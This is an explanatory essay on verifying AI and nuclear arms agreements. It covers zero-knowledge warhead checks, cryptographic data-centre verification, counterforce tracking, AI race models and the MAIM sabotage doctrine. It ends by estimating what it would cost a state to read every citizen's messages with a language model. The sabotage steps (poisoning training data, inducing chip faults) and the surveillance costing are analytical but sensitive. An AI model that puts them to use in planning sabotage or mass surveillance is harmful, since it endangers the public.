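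Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner a "dead zone". Their best example is anti-satellite weapons, which the United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed to limit in three sets of talks between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans could not find a way to prove it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a complete ban, and that the inspections needed to attempt it could reveal too much about other American satellites.

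Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone because its purpose is hidden in software and it will be part of almost everything. Their classification fits the historical record well, but they made it knowing how the negotiations had ended, and it puts only five technologies in the dead zone. A technology's classification can also change. In 1964 a proposed freeze on missiles failed partly because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch pads for its space programme. A few years later its missiles were in silos, and American analysts could easily distinguish them from space rockets.

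The computers that train AI may be easier to monitor than the software. Daley places large data centres somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. They are conspicuous industrial buildings, but one cluster of chips may serve paying customers, a research laboratory and an intelligence agency.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest agreements about behaviour, such as a ban on a certain kind of attack, instead of limits on what states may own. Other states can often see an attack without inspecting anything, but only after the damage is done.

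### Better sensors and better spying

Vaynman (2021) argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that whether better sensors solve the problem depends on where they are. A satellite photographs a base whether or not there is a treaty, so using the pictures for verification exposes nothing new. Inside the base, the host wants what she calls demonstrable control, the ability to limit what a device collects and to check that it keeps to that limit.

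A fixed camera does well on this test because both sides can agree on its resolution and where it points. A human inspector does worse. Everyone knows what human eyes can do, but although the host can choose where inspectors walk and confiscate their notes, it can't control where they look or what they remember.

AI does worst of all because the host cannot tell what a rival's software might work out from harmless-looking data, and so no longer knows what to hide. The rival could offer to explain its software, but that might give away its own military secrets, and nobody can fully explain how a neural network reaches its answers. Vaynman concluded that AI would make agreements less likely overall, although it would help states watch each other from outside. AI systems have since become much better at combining different kinds of records, which gives a host more reason to worry. Vaynman suggests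 that rivals build monitoring software together so that both understand what it can do.

Daley describes how these fears could reinforce each other. Suppose the United States and China agree to declare in advance any AI training run above a certain size, and to hand over hourly records of how they use their chips. Chinese officials notice that the records also show how often their data centres break down. Combined with satellite images and job advertisements, the records might also show when a new model is due. China therefore starts sending weekly totals instead. American analysts can no longer rule out an undeclared run, and opponents of the agreement in Washington demand a return to hourly records, along with inspections. These demands make the Chinese officials more worried.

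Better AI can make both sides more demanding, because it extracts more information from every record. It can also be used on old data, so a government has to consider what its rival's future systems might find in the records it hands over today.

Daley's loop is an argument rather than a measured effect, and it can be broken. The INF negotiators escaped a similar one by finding a check that revealed less and still satisfied both sides. Daley wants designers of AI monitoring to aim for the same thing, which he calls "filterability". The system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the host should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on.

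### Letting inspectors see part of a site

The oldest solution is managed access, in which inspectors enter a site under restrictions that protect secrets unrelated to the agreement. The host may cover equipment, lock away papers and turn off computer screens. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host can also let inspectors choose a random sample of rooms instead of opening all of them.

Like New START's random checks, this method is much more likely to catch a large violation than a small one. Inspectors who may enter 10 rooms out of 100 have about a 90 per cent chance of finding forbidden work if it fills 20 rooms, but only a 10 per cent chance if it fills one. The method also assumes that the host cannot clear a room after the inspectors choose it, and that the inspectors will recognise forbidden work even when half the equipment is covered.

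States have decades of experience with restricted inspections, such as New START's counts of covered warheads, but they have never tried the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules in a challenge inspection. Inspectors still learn things that covers can't hide, such as the layout of the site and the number of guards, and the dust on their shoes may contain useful evidence.

### A box with a red and a green light

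Managed access is not enough to check whether an object is a nuclear warhead, because the measurement itself contains secret information. An information barrier is a sealed device that measures the object's radiation, analyses the result and shows inspectors only a green or red light.

The host must be sure that the measuring device does not store or transmit the measurement, and the inspectors must be sure that nobody has rigged it to show a pass. The host usually keeps the device between inspections, which gives the host time to tamper with it. The more complicated the electronics, the harder it is for either side to rule out tampering.

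Some information barriers test whether an object has agreed attributes. Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked on such a system from 1996 to 2002. It would have confirmed that an object contained at least a minimum mass of plutonium and that the plutonium's mix of isotopes was within set limits. No treaty has used the system. Its weakness is that a cheat knows the thresholds and can prepare an object that just passes.

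Comparing a warhead with a template warhead is harder to fool, because the whole radiation pattern has to match. But someone then has to store a highly secret measurement of the template warhead or keep the warhead itself under guard for years.

### Comparing warheads without measuring a secret

*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) proposed a way to compare warheads without recording any secret information about them. The idea comes from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

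A later version uses bubble detectors, which are tubes of gel where passing neutrons create visible bubbles. A beam of neutrons shines through the warhead onto a grid of these tubes. Dense parts of the warhead block more neutrons, so the bubbles form a picture of its insides. To hide the picture, the host secretly puts bubbles in the tubes beforehand, with more where the warhead will add fewer. If the host is honest, every tube ends up with the same total.

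Here is an example with three tubes and an agreed total of 10:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubbles the host puts in beforehand | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Bubbles a genuine warhead adds | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| **Total for a genuine warhead** | **10** | **10** | **10** |
| Bubbles a fake adds | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| **Total for the fake** | **10** | **12** | **10** |

The fake has less material in the middle, so more neutrons get through and the middle tube shows 12. With a genuine warhead, inspectors see only a 10 in each of the three tubes, which they expected before they arrived.

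A dishonest host could put 8, 2 and 6 bubbles in the tubes to suit the fake. To prevent this, the inspectors have the host prepare two sets of tubes, and they decide at the last moment which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the object being checked. An honest host doesn't mind, because its two sets are identical. A dishonest host has to make one set for the genuine warhead and another for the fake. If the inspectors swap them, the tubes show 10, 8 and 10 bubbles for the genuine warhead and 10, 12 and 10 for the fake.

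Each round has a 50 per cent chance of catching the cheat, so the chance after five rounds is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 per cent. Glaser (2015), a presentation at the Los Alamos laboratory, gives it as 95 per cent. Real detectors would need far more than 10 bubbles, because neutron counts vary randomly by about the square root of the total. With a count of 10, the variation is about 3, or 30 per cent, which is enough to hide the difference between the fake and the real warhead, while with a count of 10,000 it is about 100, or 1 per cent.

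Small mistakes can reveal the secret. If the neutron source delivers only half the planned dose, the genuine warhead adds 1, 3 and 2 bubbles, and the inspectors see 9, 7 and 8. If they guess what went wrong, they can subtract each count from 10, double the results and recover the warhead's pattern of 2, 6 and 4. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues for Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, warns of this danger. It also warns that if the warhead is slightly out of line with the detectors, its edges show up in the totals. An error too small to notice in one test could still leak information over many. The host would also lose its secret if inspectors could tell new bubbles from old ones. Glaser wanted to test whether they could, according to Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles*.

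The method shows only that two objects match, not that either is a warhead. Marleau and colleagues point out that both could be empty containers. Inspectors therefore still need a reference they trust, perhaps a warhead they chose at random from a deployed missile. Marleau and colleagues see the inspectors' last-minute choice as one of the most useful parts of the scheme, and it could work with other kinds of detector.

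In their original computer simulations, Glaser and colleagues could detect the removal of 800 grams of plutonium. According to Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging*, a Princeton team led by Sébastien Philippe later showed in an experiment that it could compare objects without revealing their design. The experiment makes the physics credible, but a treaty would also need two rival governments to trust the equipment, the reference warhead and each other's handling of both.

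### Checking a data centre without reading its data

These methods aim for structured transparency, which means deciding in advance who may learn what and building the system so that nobody learns more. For AI, inspectors might want to know whether a training run stayed below an agreed number of calculations. A suitable system would check that the records are genuine, compare the total with the limit and report only "yes" or "no".

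Even these answers can reveal a secret when combined. If inspectors could choose a new limit each time, every answer would halve the range of possible totals, and ten answers would narrow it about a thousandfold. The two sides therefore have to agree on the questions as well as the form of the answers. Daley mentions recent work that measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that it would work against a hostile state.

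The most detailed plan for AI comes from Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). It has four steps:

1. While a data centre trains a model, its equipment computes a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, from the data and software it is using. The code reveals nothing about the data, but any later change to the data would produce a different code.
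2. The owner gives the codes to the inspectors and keeps the data.
3. When inspectors want to check something, the owner sends the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard together.
4. The neutral centre confirms that the data match the earlier code, runs the inspectors' tests and releases only the result.

Like New START's hosts, the owner has to commit to its records before it knows which ones the inspectors will check. The neutral centre would take the place of an impartial inspector. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a third party, but note that a rival may infiltrate it, as the CIA did in Iraq.

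The codes could come from the AI chips. Some leading chips already offer confidential computing, which lets a computer prove which program it ran and process data that its operator cannot read. This would be quick to introduce, but both countries would have to trust the chips' makers, and nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

The alternative is to put recording devices on the data centre's network cables. These could use older, simpler chips that the two countries make together. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build such devices within months, but say the cost and difficulty of using them on a large scale are still unclear. Inspectors would also have to make sure that every cable carrying data had a device.

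In both versions, people must inspect the hardware in every relevant data centre, and equipment must then monitor it continuously. The neutral centre would hide the data from inspectors, but they would still see the buildings they visit. Harack and colleagues therefore advise states to keep AI chips away from sensitive military equipment.

Inspectors could also use their tests to spy. They might present a test as a check for dangerous abilities when its real purpose is to find out whether the model contains a particular military plan. The model's owner would want to read the test first, but could then train the model to pass it. Harack and colleagues suggest that each side check the other's tests inside the protected system, though they accept that such checks may never be perfect.

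Nobody has tried the whole scheme. Harack and colleagues say that researchers still need to produce a realistic design for the neutral centre that is safe from the best state hackers. They judge that states could not yet verify rules about computing in data centres, but could after about five years of serious effort. This is plausible for declared sites, since several of the parts exist, but it is only an expert estimate. The scheme cannot find undeclared sites, or stop a rival from learning about declared ones through satellites, power use and spies.

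### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, which she also reported, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Neither government has published any terms for verification.

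An incident channel can work without inspectors, because each country decides what to tell the other. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to Voice of America. That promise would be one of the hardest to check, because inspectors would have to look inside a country's command systems to find out whether an officer or a program had approved a strike. This would also show them how the country plans to fight. Harack and colleagues expect verification of rules for AI weapons to remain limited even after five years of work.

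A promise to declare large training runs in advance would be easier to verify and would not require either country to slow down. Daley thinks both countries might want it if neither expected a small lead in AI to last. A country that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to warn its rival.

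## Does seeing more of a rival make war less likely?

States that know little about a rival's weapons tend to prepare for the worst. In the late 1950s American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on closing this "missile gap". By September 1961, with the help of the first satellite photographs, analysts had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. President Lyndon Johnson later said that before the satellites, the United States had been building weapons it did not need.

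Fear of a German bomb drove the first nuclear programme in much the same way. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Franklin Roosevelt to act, said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail, according to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). Better information might still not have stopped the work. Joseph Rotblat, who later proposed societal verification, left the project in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up on a bomb, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.

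Monitoring also lets a state wait to respond if it expects to notice a rival's build-up years before it matters. Two states that can check each other's compliance with a treaty may not need to build up arms at all.

The photographs of 1961 also helped American officials consider an attack. During that year's Berlin crisis, Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, studied how a small force of American bombers might destroy the Soviet weapons that could reach the United States. Kennedy never ordered the attack, but officials could take the idea seriously largely because they now knew how few targets there were and where to find them.

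### Finding weapons that are meant to survive

A nuclear-armed state deters attack by keeping a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that it expects to survive an attack and could use to retaliate. Nuclear weapons suit this purpose because they are small enough to hide and a few can destroy several cities. To avoid retaliation, an attacker therefore has to find and destroy nearly all of them, as the political scientist Daryl Press explains in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*.

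Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that counterforce, which means attacking a rival's weapons rather than its cities, is becoming easier. States have protected their weapons by putting them in concrete silos, hiding them and having many of them. Accurate missiles have made silos less protective, better sensors are making weapons harder to hide, and arms cuts since the Cold War have left fewer weapons to destroy.

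The loss of hardening is the best documented. A warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017, according to International Security's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a summary of Lieber and Press's argument. If two warheads are fired at the same silo and each succeeds or fails independently, the chance of destroying it is 17 per cent at the 1985 rate and 99 per cent at the 2017 rate. Accuracy matters so much because the distance at which an explosion can destroy a silo grows only with the cube root of the explosion's power, so halving a missile's miss distance is as useful as making its warhead eight times as powerful.

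Missiles on trucks and submarines rely on concealment instead. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles. Since then the United States has acquired better radar satellites, drones that can watch from outside a rival's airspace, and ground sensors that pick up the vibrations of passing vehicles. Press thinks AI adds a great deal to these because it can find the faint signature of a launcher or submarine in a lot of background noise.

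The hunters also don't have to search a whole ocean or country at once. Press describes how American forces learned the usual routes of Soviet submarines in peacetime, put sensors where the submarines had to pass, and practised following them. At times during the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea, often without the Soviet Union knowing. A force can therefore become vulnerable without any visible change, while its owner still believes it is safe.

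### What a disarming strike would need

Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. On average, five would survive. The chance that none would survive is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. If the attacker's chance against each launcher rises to 99 per cent, the average number of survivors falls to one and the chance that none would survive rises to 37 per cent. After a small improvement in tracking, a desperate government might therefore consider an attack that would previously have been almost certain to fail.

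These calculations assume that each launcher survives or is destroyed independently of the others. Suppose instead that the attacker has broken into the radio network that all the launchers use, and that this has a 95 per cent chance of revealing every launcher on the day of the attack and a 5 per cent chance of revealing none. The average number of survivors is still five, but the attacker now has a 95 per cent chance of destroying the whole force. Real forces fall between these two cases, because launchers share radios, routines and garages. Neither side can be sure how many others the discovery of one launcher would expose.

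Mixing silos and mobile launchers reduces this danger. If the country also had 200 silos, and the attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each silo and launcher, the chance of destroying all 300 would be about 5 per cent. The attacker would also need both accurate warheads for the silos and constant tracking of the launchers. Press recommends a mixed force for these reasons, and adds that a hunt for mobile weapons may take long enough to warn the victim of a larger attack.

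Experts disagree about how likely retaliation has to be to deter an attack. Some think that even a small chance of losing a city would deter any sane government. Others want retaliation to be certain, because deterrence has to work on reckless leaders in the middle of a war. Press notes that nearly all nuclear-armed states have built their forces as if the second group were right, although China accepted a vulnerable force for decades. A government that fears a disarming strike, even one unlikely to succeed, may therefore build more weapons or keep them ready to launch at short notice, which makes an accidental war more likely.

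### Tracking mobile missiles and submarines today

Only a few officials know how well any state can track another's nuclear forces, and Press thinks that even Russia and China are probably unsure how many of their weapons would survive an attack. Wars against weaker countries give some idea of how much tracking has improved. In 1991 the coalition could not confirm that its aircraft had destroyed even one Iraqi mobile launcher. In June 2025 Israel said it had destroyed about half of Iran's missile launchers in 12 days. But Israeli aircraft and drones flew over Iran almost unopposed, which they could not expect to do over Russia or China. Even so, Iran fired some 500 missiles.

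The United States has been launching a large constellation of small reconnaissance satellites since 2024 and is developing others to track moving vehicles. These satellites should shorten the gaps between passes, which give mobile launchers time to hide.

Evidence on submarines is much thinner. The OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) offers a thought experiment in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's progress, and new submarines meant to serve for decades would be out of date before their first patrol. There is no public evidence that any navy can now follow all of a major rival's submarines, but the thought experiment shows why a navy cannot assume that a submarine designed today will stay hidden for its whole working life.

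Those who hide weapons can also use new technology. They can build decoys, stay off the radio, move between satellite passes and print patterns that fool image-recognition software. It is still disputed whether AI will help deception as much as it helps searching. Press argues that even the sceptics accept that commanders will become less confident that their weapons will survive, and a loss of confidence can cause a crisis even if the tracking works badly.

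Verification needs less information than an attack does. A monthly count of launchers at their bases may be enough to check a limit on them, but an attacker has to know where each launcher will be when the warhead arrives. During a missile's half-hour flight, a truck moving at 30 kilometres an hour can go up to 15 kilometres in any direction, which leaves an area of about 700 square kilometres to search. A treaty can protect launchers by having them gather for a count and then letting them disperse, or by releasing pictures only after a delay. Near-universal monitoring would remove that protection, because constant tracking of every launcher could be used for aiming as well as for counting.

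### When only one side can see

Better sensors will expose some countries more than others. According to an article in International Security, the gap between strong and weak nuclear states will widen, since the strongest can afford both to protect their own weapons and to threaten everyone else's. A weak state that expects to lose its weapons early in a war has a reason to use them first. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, describes the worry that smaller nuclear states would "go early and go massively". Better sensors may therefore make the stronger side less safe in a crisis, even if it never meant to attack.

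Arms cuts could make this worse. During the Cold War, only nuclear weapons could destroy hardened silos, and an attacker usually needed several warheads for each. Equal cuts removed attacking weapons as well as targets, so they could leave both sides safer. Precise conventional weapons, missile defences and submarine-hunting forces now threaten the same targets, and nuclear treaties do not limit them. In the example above, suppose both sides cut from 300 weapons to 50 and the attacker still had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. The probability of destroying them all would rise from 5 to 61 per cent.

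Lieber and Press conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid reducing its arsenal. They accept that this might lead rivals to build more, but think an arms race is nearly inevitable because the same sensors and precision weapons are essential to conventional warfare. Their argument is stronger as a warning against very small arsenals than as a case for more counterforce. China's new silo fields may be partly a response to American counterforce capabilities, and they give the United States hundreds of extra targets.

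Making transparency mutual would solve only part of the problem. If two rivals can count each other's weapons, both can see that they are not falling behind. If both can also track every weapon, each could disarm the other by attacking first, and each would know that the other knew this. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". In a crisis, both sides would be safer if each knew how many weapons the other had but not where they were.

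### Does knowing a rival's progress speed up a race?

A state that learns how close its rival is to a new technology may hurry and take more risks. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman studied this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), using a simple model of teams racing to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

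Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and both know that one is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.9, the other team could win by choosing slightly less than 0.7, and it would prefer a nearly 70 per cent chance of success to losing. The leader therefore has to lower its own safety to 0.2, where the other team can no longer win by choosing a lower level. The leader then wins, with an 80 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If it had been ahead by 1 or more, it could have won with complete safety.

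The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the model's formulas. A higher maximum capability means skill matters more than cutting corners.

| Maximum capability | Enmity | Teams don't know even their own capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

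Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information increases the danger. However, the largest differences come from teams learning about their own capabilities, and a state knows its own capabilities whether or not it monitors a rival. The last two columns are therefore the relevant ones for monitoring. They show that openness between the teams makes a disaster more likely in the first two rows, has no effect in the third and makes it less likely in the fourth.

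The result also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues changed the model so that luck plays a part. A 0.2 lead in score might give a state a 55 per cent chance of winning if the race is not very decisive, and an 88 per cent chance if it is highly decisive. Knowing each other's capabilities still makes evenly matched states take more risks, but it makes unevenly matched ones take fewer. They found that the second effect was larger except in highly decisive races, so openness usually reduced the risk.

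Other work finds that a state's reaction depends on its position. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) suggests that certainty about what superintelligence requires might encourage a confident leader to race. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a moderately hostile country that is behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. People may be less patient. In the game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind chose unsafe development more often. A game among volunteers is weak evidence about governments, but the other results come only from equations.

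States may gain more from seeing whether a rival has stopped than from seeing how far it has got. Fudenberg and Koh (*Racing to Ruin*, 2026) model two firms whose research could cause a disaster that ruins both, and note that the model may also apply to countries. Once the risk is high enough, each firm would stop if the other did. If each can immediately see the other stop, the race ends at or before a definite point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and stop too. If firms find out too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may keep racing until disaster strikes.

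Faster detection does not always help in this model. If the firms only partly trust each other to be rational, a firm that would quickly detect its rival's decision may wait for the rival to stop first. Both may then wait. Very fast detection, however, makes stopping attractive again.

These models imply that monitoring is better when it shows whether a rival is keeping to an agreed limit without revealing how close it is to a breakthrough. The yes-or-no checks proposed for data centres would do this, if they worked.

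### Sabotaging a rival's AI project

If a state discovers that its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, it may attack instead of racing to keep up. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) try to use this threat to create stability. Their concern is superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work. A country with superintelligence might be able to find every enemy submarine or stop every incoming missile, but it might also lose control of the AI and endanger everyone.

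"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that rivals would sabotage a state's bid for AI dominance before it succeeded, and that governments which expect this will not make one. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, states threaten to attack before the new weapon exists, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence.

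A state would begin by spying on the project. It might then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, which the developers could mistake for ordinary faults. If that failed, it could openly hack the data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the building, and finally threaten other things the rival valued. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree in advance on the meaning of each step, and to put large data centres far from cities. They doubt that a government could protect a project by burying it, because construction would take three to five times as long and spies and hackers could still reach it.

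MAIM depends on clear observation. Nuclear deterrence requires a state to recognise an attack on it, but MAIM requires it to recognise that a rival will soon succeed, and to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that serves ordinary customers. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore suggest inspections, including some by AI systems that would report only whether a site was following the rules. They compare these inspections to the flights under the Open Skies Treaty.

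Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that states could see a rival's AI progress well enough for deterrence to work. Chips and data centres are the easiest things to count, but a better algorithm can matter as much and leaves little physical evidence. His example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025. Progress might also come too quickly for spies to report, or be spread across many laboratories. Spying could itself cause a confrontation, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can probably also steal its methods.

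Arnold describes two mistakes the United States could make. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service, mistake this for a superintelligence project, and attack. Or it might miss a real project until too late. Each side also knows that the other is afraid of missing something, which gives both a reason to attack early. He thinks China has the advantage in spying, because American laboratories have poor security and Chinese ones have close ties to a government that can watch everyone around them. One-sided transparency could therefore favour China in AI, though it favours the United States in nuclear forces.

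Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM, and that clear warnings and inspections would reduce them. They also deny that a threat needs a precise trigger, since the United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response. Their main example of a trigger is AI research that runs entirely without people. David Abecassis, another critic, fears such research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, but Hendrycks and Khoja say most forecasts estimate months or years, which would leave time to act.

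This fairly answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it does not solve the problem of observing rivals. A laboratory could hand its research over to AI systems without changing its building or chips, and with little change in its electricity use. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* likewise argues that states could not monitor the proposed triggers, and questions whether sabotage would reliably stop progress.

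Another objection is that the threat might not deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that a government which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose winning is worth 100, and stopping and being sabotaged are both worth zero. Even with a 90 per cent chance of sabotage, continuing has an expected value of 10, so the government carries on. If being sabotaged were instead worth −20, the expected value of continuing would be 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 20, or −8, and the government would stop. Hendrycks and Khoja point to such extra drawbacks, including the expense of defending the project and the risk of further escalation. But then the threats that deter best are also the most likely to start a war if a government carries them out.

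*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that better security and surveillance might one day make secret sabotage impossible. States could then enforce MAIM only by threatening missile strikes, which would be far more dangerous.

Past attacks on nuclear programmes suggest that sabotage can work but often makes a programme harder to see. Israel's bombing of Syria's reactor in 2007 ended that project without a war. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put far more effort into the secret enrichment programme that inspectors later missed. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. The 2025 strikes badly damaged Iran's plants, but inspectors have not been able to check its highly enriched uranium since.

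The risk of war may depend more on when a state discovers a rival's weapons programme than on whether it does. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe in which a strong state's estimate of when a rival will finish a weapon predicts preventive war better than the programme's existence does. If monitoring reveals a project early, the states have time to bargain, but a discovery just before completion may prompt an attack.

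Some critics would rather reduce the incentive to attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and assurance instead of threats of preventive war. RAND, an American research organisation, has described a strategy called AGI Rideout, which would help the United States withstand a rival's AI-enabled attacks and so make the rival's progress less of an emergency.

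The leading country could also try to prove that it would not use its advantage to attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses having the United States hand valuable assets to a third party and forfeit them if it broke its promise, or build weapons that physically could not carry out a first strike. According to the paper, the United States is very unlikely to agree to such measures today. They would also need verification, so the problem of observation would remain.

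### Acting on an ambiguous warning

In a crisis, a government may have to decide before it can check what its sensors have found. On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged this to be a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have used many more missiles. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. In November 1979 American screens showed a huge Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training program by mistake. Officers ended the alarm within minutes by checking with the crews of the warning satellites and radars, independent sensors that had shown no attack.

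A warning about a secret AI project would be harder to check. Suppose an intelligence agency thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is close to a decisive AI system. It then notices chips moving to a guarded site, which would happen in 90 per cent of cases where the rival is close and 10 per cent of cases where it is not. The chance that the rival is close rises to 32 per cent, so the warning would still be false about two times in three.

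A frightened government might attack anyway. If it valued the damage from the rival's success at 100 and the harm it would suffer from a successful attack at 20, attacking would seem worthwhile whenever the chance of the rival's success was above 20 per cent. A second, independent sign, as reliable as the first, would raise that chance to 81 per cent. If the agency looked for the second sign and did not find it, the chance would fall back to 5 per cent and the government would wait.

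The second check helps only if the government has time for it and is willing to accept the result. Inspectors provided such a check before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but the United States did not accept it. The two signs must also be independent of each other, and they are not if the same AI system misreads both or the rival has planted both.

The new American-Chinese channel for AI incidents could provide another check by letting one government ask the other about a suspicious site. A government with something to hide would give the same reassuring answer as an innocent one. The answer would therefore be much more credible if inspectors could visit the site before the deadline for a decision.

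## What does AI surveillance do to a government's power over its own people?

A government that suspects a foreign laboratory can only ask questions, make threats or attack, but at home it can send the police. The need for labour has usually limited this domestic power. People have to report suspicious neighbours, open letters, judge whether the writers are dangerous and make arrests. All of these people cost money, and any of them may refuse, warn the target or change sides.

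AI can do most of the reading and judging involved in surveillance, and some of the work of informants. It can identify people for a small police force to arrest, but officers still have to make the arrests.

### The Stasi's staff

Before computers were common, the Stasi, communist East Germany's Ministry for State Security, came about as close as any security service has to watching a whole population. By 1988 it had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, according to the BStU, the archive that took over its files. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives the country's population as 16 million, so the Stasi had one employee or informer for every 57 people. China would need about 24.5 million employees and informers to match that ratio today.

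Controlling the post occupied 2,192 Stasi officers in October 1989, although East Germany's constitution had nominally protected the privacy of mail since 1949. According to the Stasi archive's Mediathek, officers in postal uniforms worked in hidden rooms at the 15 main sorting offices. They compared envelopes with boards of wanted names and addresses and picked out any that looked suspicious. Couriers took these to Stasi buildings, where staff steamed them open, copied them and sealed them again, usually within 12 hours. Other staff kept a card index of who wrote to whom.

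The Stasi closely read only the letters it had selected. It also failed to save the East German government. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces, who had prepared to stop them, did not intervene. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. The Stasi had plenty of information about the opposition, but the country's leaders were no longer willing to use enough force.

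### What would it cost to read everyone's messages?

A language model can now do the reading. Suppose a person sends and receives 100 messages a day, averaging 20 words each. That is 2,000 words, or roughly 3,000 tokens, the word fragments in which AI companies measure text. The model's instructions and its notes on the person from earlier days might add 1,000 tokens, and its report might take another 200.

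Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* lists Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, at $0.50 per million tokens read and $2.50 per million written for customers who can wait for the results.

| | Tokens a day | Price per million | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading messages, instructions and notes | 4,000 | $0.50 | $0.0020 |
| Writing a report | 200 | $2.50 | $0.0005 |
| **Total for one person** | | | **$0.0025** |

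Reading one person's messages with AI would cost about 91 cents a year. Reading everyone's would cost $15 million a year in a country the size of East Germany, about $310 million in the United States and about $1.3 billion in China. China's government spends very roughly $200 billion a year on public security, so this would add less than 1 per cent to that spending.

Employing people to read everyone's messages would be implausibly expensive. An officer who reads 200 words a minute needs ten minutes for each person's messages and gets through 48 people in an eight-hour day. Covering 16 million people would take about 330,000 officers on duty every day, more than the Stasi's employees and informers combined.

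The estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. Getting results immediately would double the cost. Including an hour of conversation a day would add about 12,000 tokens a day and $2.19 a year per person, plus the cost of turning speech into text. A state could save up to half by reading each message only once, rather than once for the sender and again for the recipient. A secret police force would run a free model on its own computers instead of sending its files to an American company, and might pay more or less than the list price. These differences don't change the conclusion much, because even at ten times the cost, a year's reading would come to about $9 a person.

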